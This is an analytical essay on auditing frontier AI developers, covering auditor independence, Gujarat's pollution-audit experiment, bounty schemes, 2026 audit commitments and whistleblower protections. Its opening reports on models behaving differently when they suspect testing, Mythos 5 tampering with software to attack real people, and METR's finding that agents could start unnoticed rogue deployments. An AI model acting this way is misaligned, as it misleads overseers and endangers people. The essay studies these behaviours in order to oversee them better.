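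A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found a connection between test awareness and a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offered little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the good results.

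Bad audit results need less discounting than good ones. In July 2026, during one of the institute's own security tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. In replications, it frequently attacked even when it said, in answer to a direct question, that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model suspects a simulation.

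Access to the company's training records would help auditors interpret their findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a phase of OpenAI's o3 training in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. An outsider who received only the finished model would have missed the rise.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples of past use do not help people anticipate new problems. Both spoke to Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Their methods serve different purposes, and an auditor could use samples of real use to check whether test results hold outside the test.

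### Documents, people and redactions

Chiodo also thinks auditors rely too much on documents. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. Brundage and colleagues ask for access to both documents and people, with interviews even at the first level.

The release example supports using both interviews and documents. The head of testing could point the auditor to the 10 June draft in one conversation, while searching the firm's files might take weeks. But she and the product manager disagree about the edit, and the dated versions at least show what changed and who changed it. Staff may also hesitate to criticise their managers, especially if the managers can work out who talked.

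Few people can do these audits. According to Chiodo, an audit team needs an expert for each role on the development team and cannot audit a role for which it has no expert. Auditing launch pressure requires other skills, because someone who can judge a test of hacking ability may know little about executive pay. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists as subcontractors, but they warn that audit quality could fall if the profession grows too fast.

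Even a good audit may be published with parts missing. In September 2026 Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the right to publish what they found at Anthropic. Under his proposal, the company could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving the right to redact has already failed on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called redaction "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

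Auditors have to redact some details, such as security flaws, but the grounds for redaction could easily cover evidence of pressure too. The firm might claim that its knowledge of a rival's launch date was proprietary and that its lawyers' advice on the bonus was privileged. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary. An overseer with the full report could then check whether the firm had cut the embarrassing parts from the summary.

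### What outside assessors have reported

METR, the nonprofit that tested o3, has published several assessments that went beyond a model's test scores. In August 2025 it used OpenAI's answers to questions about how the company had developed GPT-5, and concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through the routes METR examined. METR had to rely on OpenAI's word for those answers, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. Two months later, METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

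METR was more critical in 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR examined non-public material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Criticising the argument is different from finding that the risk was high. The review is still a good sign of METR's independence, because METR publicly disagreed with a company that had given it access.

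The broadest assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, along with information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, an expert also spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining how a malicious Claude might start running copies of itself unnoticed.

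METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it released (backlist, *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*).

By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, this work comes closer to the second level than METR's 2025 assessment of GPT-5 did, because METR saw unreleased models and evidence about how the companies controlled them. But the only motives it studied were those of AI agents. None of the four assessments tried to establish whether a manager had shortened a test to meet a launch date, or who stood to gain from shortening it.

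## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies often choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who asks why a manager cut a test short may be questioning a customer. Under this arrangement, called auditee-pays, the company can also hire a different auditor next year. Audits exist because a company's interests may conflict with the public's. Auditee-pays adds a second conflict of interest, because an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client.

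Suppose the firm in the release example pays its auditor $1 million a year, of which $300,000 is profit. If the auditor reports that the firm cut its tests, there is a 50% chance that the firm will replace it, at a cost of four more years' profit, or $1.2 million. The expected cost of candour is therefore $600,000. If the auditor softens the report, the truth will come out only after an accident, which has a 1% chance of happening. Even if the scandal then cost the auditor $20 million, the expected cost of softening would be only $200,000. (All these figures are invented.)

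The auditor can give in to this pressure without lying, for example by writing that the firm's testing "could be strengthened" when it means that the testing was inadequate. Brundage and colleagues warn that the bias may be unconscious, and that auditing can decline into rubber-stamping, as they say happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. They think that making the fee independent of the findings is not enough, because the auditor may still hope for next year's contract.

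Evaluators who charge nothing face a milder version of the problem. A developer that dislikes their report can refuse them access to its next model, which would leave them with little to report.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors paid by the firms they audit comes from factories. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its waste water and smoke.

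Auditors needed a licence, which the regulator could withdraw for false reports. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that submitted no audit risked closure. Despite these seemingly strict rules, some auditors were probably making up their readings. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant.

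The sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
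- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also had a second team recheck a sample of plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. They could then compare the team's findings with the auditors' reports.

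| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of soot and dust that fell just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, as a share of all readings | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors.

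About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, from an average of 191. The legal limit is 30, which helps explain why the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, made most of the reductions. The effect on air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall estimate also relies partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

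Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. Their diagnosis seems most likely to apply to AI. The same audit firms became more or less truthful depending on who hired them and who checked their work, and there is no obvious reason AI auditors would be different. The 29% figure should not carry over, however, because Gujarat's auditors were selling a cheap product that few people read, whereas well-known AI evaluators have public reputations to protect.

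The remedy used in Gujarat may work less well for AI audits, because rechecks would do more to keep auditors honest about facts than about judgments. There, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment a few days later. A second auditor could likewise rerun a test on the same version of an AI model, or confirm that only six of nine planned tests took place. But it could not check in the same way whether an executive had a good enough reason to refuse more time, since two honest auditors might disagree.

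Gujarat's regulator also acted on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants at least once. A truthful report could cost a plant a lot of money, which gave it a reason to pollute less. If nobody penalises a developer for bad audit results, better auditing may make reports more accurate without changing what the developer does.

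### Ways to make auditors less dependent

Random assignment stops a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. In the invented example, the firm could no longer punish a harsh report, so the auditor would lose nothing by being candid. Random assignment is harder in AI because auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the specialised nonprofits and government institutes that assess frontier AI. Some of them used to work for the developers, and not all are suited to every audit. A public body could instead choose at random from a short list of teams qualified for a particular audit, and let the developer object only if it could show a conflict of interest.

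If auditors are assigned at random, their fees need to come from a shared pool. Otherwise a company can offer its assigned auditor too little to do the work, or pay extra for a favorable report. The pool would need little money by this industry's standards. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $67 billion a year, so a 0.01% levy would raise $6.7 million a year, probably enough for a third-level audit under the scheme of Brundage and colleagues. Developers should not run the pool, because whoever controls it could weaken the auditors by cutting their funding.

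Brundage and colleagues also discuss payment by business customers or insurers. Insurers are attractive payers because they lose money if an auditor understates a risk, but they cover only what the developer would have to pay. In the release example, that is $5 billion of a $50 billion accident, so an auditor working for the insurer would have little financial reason to worry about the other $45 billion. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model because they find little evidence on the alternatives, but they wanted progress toward one by the end of 2026.

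A limit on the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one client is meant to ensure that the auditor can survive losing that client. In other industries the benchmark is typically 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. Frontier AI has too few developers for the usual limits to work easily. An auditor that earned all its revenue from six of them, in equal shares, would get 16.7% from each. It could meet the 15% limit by also auditing smaller AI companies, or regulators could set a higher limit.

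Even under a limit, a harsh report on one developer might put off the other five.

A ban on selling other services to audit clients addresses a different source of dependence. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal, and in 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. An AI auditor that helped a developer write its safety framework would be checking its own advice. Under such a ban, the auditor could still advise companies it doesn't audit.

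Waiting periods between jobs are meant to keep auditors from favoring a developer they used to work for or hope to join. Brundage and colleagues want them both for auditors who join developers and for developers' staff who become auditors. A long wait would exclude many of the people who best understand frontier models, so they suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks on an audit without leading it. Lead auditors should also hold no direct stake in the company they audit. Former employees of a private company may find this difficult because they may be unable to sell their shares quickly.

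Finally, governments could create a body to audit the auditors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does this for financial auditing. Congress created it after Enron's collapse to set standards for auditors, inspect their work and punish them. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit version for AI that could repeat an audit with the same access and revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would then have a reason to fear being too lenient. In the invented example, a 20% chance that a repeat audit would expose the softened report would raise the expected cost of softening it from $200,000 to $4 million.

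The accounting board's record is mixed. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, and in 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditors had gathered too little evidence. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An employee who left the board for the accounting firm KPMG in 2015 brought confidential inspection plans, and KPMG later paid a $50 million penalty in a case that included its use of such information.

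Such a body also needs protection from politicians. The US government has an AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the members of an oversight board, and giving many of its seats to people from outside both AI and auditing.

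### Why bounties can backfire

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a mathematical model to argue that paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch would fail. The model's 50 auditors and 50 AI companies gradually copy their most successful peers. An auditor can be thorough, which costs it one unit of profit, or cheap. Thorough auditors catch unsafe companies 60% of the time in the main example, and cheap ones never do. The government cannot tell the two kinds apart, but the companies can, and they choose how to act after seeing which kind they face.

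Suppose that companies behave safely only when their auditor is thorough, and that the government pays the auditor a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company it catches. A thorough audit costs 1, and because it makes companies behave safely, the auditor earns no bounty and ends up with −1. A cheap auditor also catches nobody, but it spends nothing and ends up with 0. Auditors therefore learn to be cheap, and companies go back to being unsafe.

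Bova's alternative is to pay every auditor 1.2 in advance and take the money back if the government discovers an unsafe company that the auditor missed. A thorough auditor then keeps 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, while a cheap one loses its payment and gets 0. Auditors do better by being thorough whenever the payment exceeds the extra cost of a thorough audit. In the model, this makes thorough auditors much more common, though not universal.

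These payments can also cause what Bova calls overregulation, in which auditors slow companies down even though the danger is low and the benefit of speed is high. Larger payments bring in more thorough auditors even where they aren't needed. A higher detection rate can also push companies to be safe when society would gain more if they took the risk. With the main example's settings, a detection rate of about 60% gives the best balance. A government designing such a scheme would not know in advance how great the danger is or how valuable speed is.

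The warning is reasonable, but the basic model defines social welfare as the sum of the companies' own payoffs. If an accident would also harm outsiders, as in the release example, more caution would be justified than the model implies. (Bova considers such harms separately.) The payments also help less in a market of about 10 AI companies than in one of 50, and the frontier has even fewer than 10.

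The bigger practical problem is finding out what an auditor missed. If a reckless launch has a 1% chance of causing an accident, a government that waits for accidents will almost never take its money back. Gujarat rechecked a sample of readings whether or not anything had gone wrong. Its accuracy bonus rewarded auditors for matching the recheck, so an auditor could earn it even at a clean plant.

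### What developers and governments have agreed to

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is the broadest current commitment to outside audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that companies should have: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

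The accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government task force behind the accord had started work and told developers to report incidents.

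On 3 December the task force and the six companies set their first dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December. They must have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

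Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, is one of the task force's vice chairs, so the group that set the deadlines includes a potential customer of the companies.

Letting companies hire their own auditors is quick, needs no new law, and lets a developer pick people it trusts with its secrets. A White House official told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that the companies have the most expertise. But if six companies hire auditors by the same date, payment by the audited company could become the norm just when Brundage and colleagues hoped the industry would be moving away from it. A low fee would be a warning sign, as it was in Gujarat. A company that paid $200,000 for an audit of its whole organisation could not expect second-level assurance, which costs $1 million or more.

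Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law to do so. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory and done by separate, licensed firms, so a legal duty and formal independence do not prevent a company from seeking out a lenient auditor. Much will depend on whether Illinois officials check the auditors' work and reject bad reports.

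*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Hassabis had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. FINRA's members fund it, but it can fine them or expel them from the industry because brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong. If an AI body lacked similar legal backing, a developer could quit the first time one of its models failed a test.

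In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for other developers. These are outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. Rubio-Licht, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators.

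| | Gujarat's new system | White House accord | Anthropic's embedded evaluators | A standards body like FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Random | Each company hires its own auditor | Anthropic decides whom to admit | The body would do the testing itself |
| Payment | Central pool | The company | METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers | Members' fees |
| Access | Three visits a year | Enough to judge whether controls work | Like an employee's, including training | Models before release |
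| Publication | Reports go to the regulator | Reports go to a board committee | Evaluators may publish, with some redactions | Disciplinary decisions |
| Sanction | Fines, closure or loss of utilities for plants; loss of licence for auditors | None | Bad publicity | Fines or expulsion |
| State in early December 2026 | Completed as an experiment | Dates set for hiring auditors | Promised in September | Under discussion |

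None of the AI arrangements has outsiders both choose and pay the auditor, and none includes rechecks like Gujarat's. Anthropic's plan is the strongest on access and publication, while a body like FINRA would be the strongest on sanctions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find.

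Little of this has happened yet. The accord has produced deadlines for hiring auditors, Illinois's audits are more than a year away, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Most of the completed work consists of voluntary assessments such as METR's, including the one for which an outside expert spent three weeks inside Anthropic.

### A desk inside the company

Embedded evaluators have better access to evidence, but they also work alongside the people they may have to criticise. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, described to Krywko how auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and find that the staff have become "almost your friends". Edwards, the law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Capture means that an overseer gradually adopts the interests of those it checks, and it can happen through these friendships even when no money is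 involved.

Keeping auditors at a distance also has drawbacks. An auditor who arrives after a launch is too late to warn the board about it, and one who sees only the finished model may miss what happened in training. Chiodo himself wants auditors to have access to people, and people tend to speak more freely to someone they know.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since some regulators place supervisors inside large banks. But the example also suggests a risk that the banks will capture their supervisors. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review how it supervised banks. One person he interviewed reported seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. Yet bank supervisors work for a public agency that pays them and can give the bank orders, whereas Anthropic would admit its evaluators voluntarily and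 could stop admitting them.

Nuclear plant inspection is better designed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating plant, usually at least two, and normally moves them after seven years at most. The commission employs them and recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry, so a plant's owner can't replace an inspector for being strict. An AI version could combine embedded evaluators with shorter postings, payment from a pool and a second team that is never stationed on site. If an embedded evaluator softened five findings in a year and the second team rechecked each finding with a 20% probability, the team would have a 67% chance of rechecking at least one softened finding.

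I think the case for giving evaluators closer access is stronger than the case against it, provided that someone other than the audited company chooses, pays and rotates them. Without those protections, embedding evaluators in the company could make their reports less trustworthy while increasing public confidence in them.

### Disputes over the evaluators themselves

The organisations that could do these audits have ties to AI developers. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives see existing evaluators as too close to the leading developers. People at METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, have drawn particular criticism. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

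METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The first point addresses fees, but METR still needs the developers' cooperation to see their unreleased models. The second is relevant, but a rule on conflicts of interest would normally also consider when talks about the appointment began. A tie of this kind is a good reason to disclose the relationship and have someone without it review the findings, though it is no evidence that the investigators softened anything.

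Critics also object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a serious danger. A belief that AI is dangerous might make an evaluator too harsh, whereas friendship with developers might make it too lenient. METR's published reviews do not clearly support either complaint, since METR agreed with the conclusion of one Anthropic risk report and criticised another.

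Replacing these groups with ordinary businesses would bring different ties. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI for paying clients and depends heavily on government work. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and omit important matters, such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Developers' staff and safety officials reply that AI research has always been a small community, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judging the models. Both points are probably true, and they make it more important to know who each evaluator has worked for, who pays them and whose shares they own. Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, which developers and evaluators could start without waiting for a law.

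## How insiders can report pressure, and at what cost

In the invented audit, the auditor learned only after the launch that an executive had refused the testers more time because of a rival. The testers knew almost two weeks before the launch, when they could still have warned someone.

Staff often have evidence of this kind. A tester knows which tests the team planned before the schedule changed, and the person who wrote a risk assessment knows what a manager changed in it. A whole team may know that leaders set a launch date before the test results came in. Most of the public evidence about OpenAI's shortened tests of GPT-4o and o3 came from people involved in the testing who spoke to journalists.

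Insiders can also be wrong, because each sees only part of the company. An engineer who notices that three tests have disappeared from the plan may not know that a better one replaced them.

### Where a concern can go

Suppose the head of testing decides to act on 24 June, when the final risk assessment leaves out her estimate. The firm will launch in six days.

Her quickest route is to tell a manager, who could restore the estimate that afternoon. But she would have no anonymity, and the manager may be the person who refused the extra time.

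California's SB 53 also requires large developers to give staff who handle serious risks an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the reporter every month and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses. On that schedule, the board might not see her report until nearly three months after the launch. The company may also work out who she is, because few people knew the estimate. LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, notes that the act does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the reporter.

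A faster route would be to write directly to the board, or to a board committee that can halt a release, as OpenAI's can. Directors can probably receive a protected report under SB 53, which does not name them but includes anyone with authority over the employee.

She could instead go to California's attorney general or a federal authority. Her report would be exempt from public records laws, but LawAI finds no requirement that officials keep her identity confidential, and no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene if the firm has broken no law. The EU's AI Office runs an online tool that lets officials question a reporter who stays anonymous, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and normally to give feedback within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act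 Whistleblower Tool*. Those timelines are reasonable for investigating past conduct but too slow for a launch six days away.

An outside evaluator such as METR might understand an insider's evidence sooner than a regulator would, but SB 53 does not list evaluators among the protected recipients, so she would depend on what her employer had authorised her to share.

An insider who goes to a journalist could get the story published before the launch without being named. She would probably be breaking her confidentiality agreement, and SB 53 does not explicitly protect disclosures to the public, even when the danger is imminent. Still, overseers have learned more about rushed testing from the press than through any of the protected reporting channels.

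### What the laws protect

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for certain reports. The main laws and proposals for AI differ on who may report and what they may report.

| | California SB 53 | EU Whistleblowing Directive | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Explicitly covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025; still a proposal in August 2026 |
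| Contractors | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Lawful but dangerous conduct | Covered only for staff who handle serious risks, and only if a catastrophe could result | Generally not covered, though evading the purpose of a law counts as a breach | Covered if the employer fails to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" |
| Concerns short of catastrophe | Covered if they involve a breach of law | Covered if they involve a breach of the EU laws on its list | Covered |
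| Protected recipients | Managers, some colleagues, the attorney general, federal authorities | Internal channels and public authorities; the public in limited cases | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| Remedies for retaliation | Damages, court orders and legal fees; a state fine of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement and back pay | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

Under SB 53, the head of testing could report a lawful decision to cut her tests only if she had reasonable cause to believe that it created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A $50 billion accident is large enough, but it would also have to happen in one of the ways the act lists, and the act leaves unclear whether a 1% chance is enough. She is almost certainly among the employees who may make such a report. A sales engineer who saw the same emails probably is not, although LawAI expects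 that courts may have to decide which employees qualify.

Any employee can report a breach of SB 53, including a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. If the framework promised nine tests, even a sales engineer could safely report that the firm ran only six. But if it promised only "appropriate testing", running six may be lawful, so vague wording also limits what staff can safely report.

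Contractors lost their protection while the bill was moving through the legislature, according to the California State Assembly. This is a serious gap, because developers often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial danger to the public, even if it falls short of a catastrophe.

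The EU directive covers the widest range of people, including suppliers, job applicants, shareholders and former staff. It also protects going public if the authorities fail to act on a report or the reporter reasonably believes the danger is imminent. But Koivula and Koch, in their guide to the directive, find it unclear whether it covers risks that arise only from internal deployment. The directive also applies only if EU law governs the reporter's work. A tester with a Californian contract could report to the AI Office but could not rely on the directive if her employer then dismissed her.

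The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill most of these gaps. The bill would even protect someone who reported weak security around an advanced model before anyone had stolen the model. Its standard of danger uses the same words as existing federal law for government employees. Courts applying that standard consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm is, so a 1% chance of disaster might still be hard to judge.

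Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill with support from both parties. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). AIWI, an AI whistleblower support group that Koch founded, wants Congress to also protect people who go public when other routes have failed, and to ban confidentiality agreements that discourage reports. Under the bill, nobody could sign away the right to sue, but an employee who has signed a threatening agreement may not know that.

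### The promise not to criticise OpenAI

OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo refused, with nearly $2 million at stake. After Vox reported the terms that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the promise. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares.

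The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

SB 53 partly addresses both complaints. It bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, and it lets them report some dangers that break no law. But a developer can still forbid its staff to tell the public most of what they know. And OpenAI dropped its harshest terms because of bad publicity, before any AI whistleblower law required it to.

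### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

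Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety overseers, that they had followed the working norms of the time. They denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, and warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and unsure of the rules.

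The most specific dispute concerns METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was METR's technical contact for that investigation. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not explain what he had done wrong. He also said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

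Nobody disputes that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR. The dispute is over what he shared or how he shared it. OpenAI could support its account by showing an independent reviewer the policy and the messages it says broke that policy. The researchers' account would look stronger if other staff had shared similar material without punishment. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who criticise it.

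California law might help the researchers if they had also raised a protected concern with a manager or an official. They would first have to show that this report probably contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Talking to METR would not count as a protected report under SB 53 or the federal bill, because neither lists outside evaluators as recipients. An employee whom a developer assigns to help its evaluators could therefore be dismissed for helping them too much, and no whistleblower law would clearly prohibit the dismissal.

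OpenAI had dismissed people in similar circumstances before. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner after he shared a safety document with three outside researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* discussed his account at the time. Aschenbrenner said that he had removed the sensitive parts of the document, and that managers were already unhappy that he had sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that the memo was the reason. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and said her objections had played no part.

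These cases do not prove retaliation, and people who take safety seriously can break rules too. But the cases make it harder for remaining staff to tell what they can safely do, and fear can silence people even if every dismissal was justified. In September, a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had already cited reports that OpenAI restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures. By the end of October, 20 House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

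### What 1,224 employees signed

Employees can describe the pressure they work under much more safely as a group. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the public letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They said each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing that automation, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

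Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from 28 July, before all the signatures were in:

| Company | Signatures | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Korbak and colleagues later put OpenAI's total at 394, or 3.8% of the same headcount. LinkedIn's figures are rough and include many people who do not work on research, so we can infer little from the share about what the other 96% believe.

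These employees probably risked little by signing, since Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed and both companies endorsed the letter. The letter is good evidence that many insiders, including senior ones, think competition makes it hard to slow down. But it doesn't identify a specific launch, deadline or overruled tester, so an overseer would still need someone to disclose what happened in a particular case.

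### What an insider stands to gain or lose

Reporting a rushed launch also has an externality, but this time the decision-maker bears the cost and others get the benefit. Suppose the head of testing would lose $2 million in shares if she left now, and reporting to a regulator carries a 30% chance of dismissal. Her expected loss is $600,000, without counting her salary or later career. If the report has even a 10% chance of preventing the early release, it spares people outside the firm an expected $45 million of harm, but nobody pays her a share of that.

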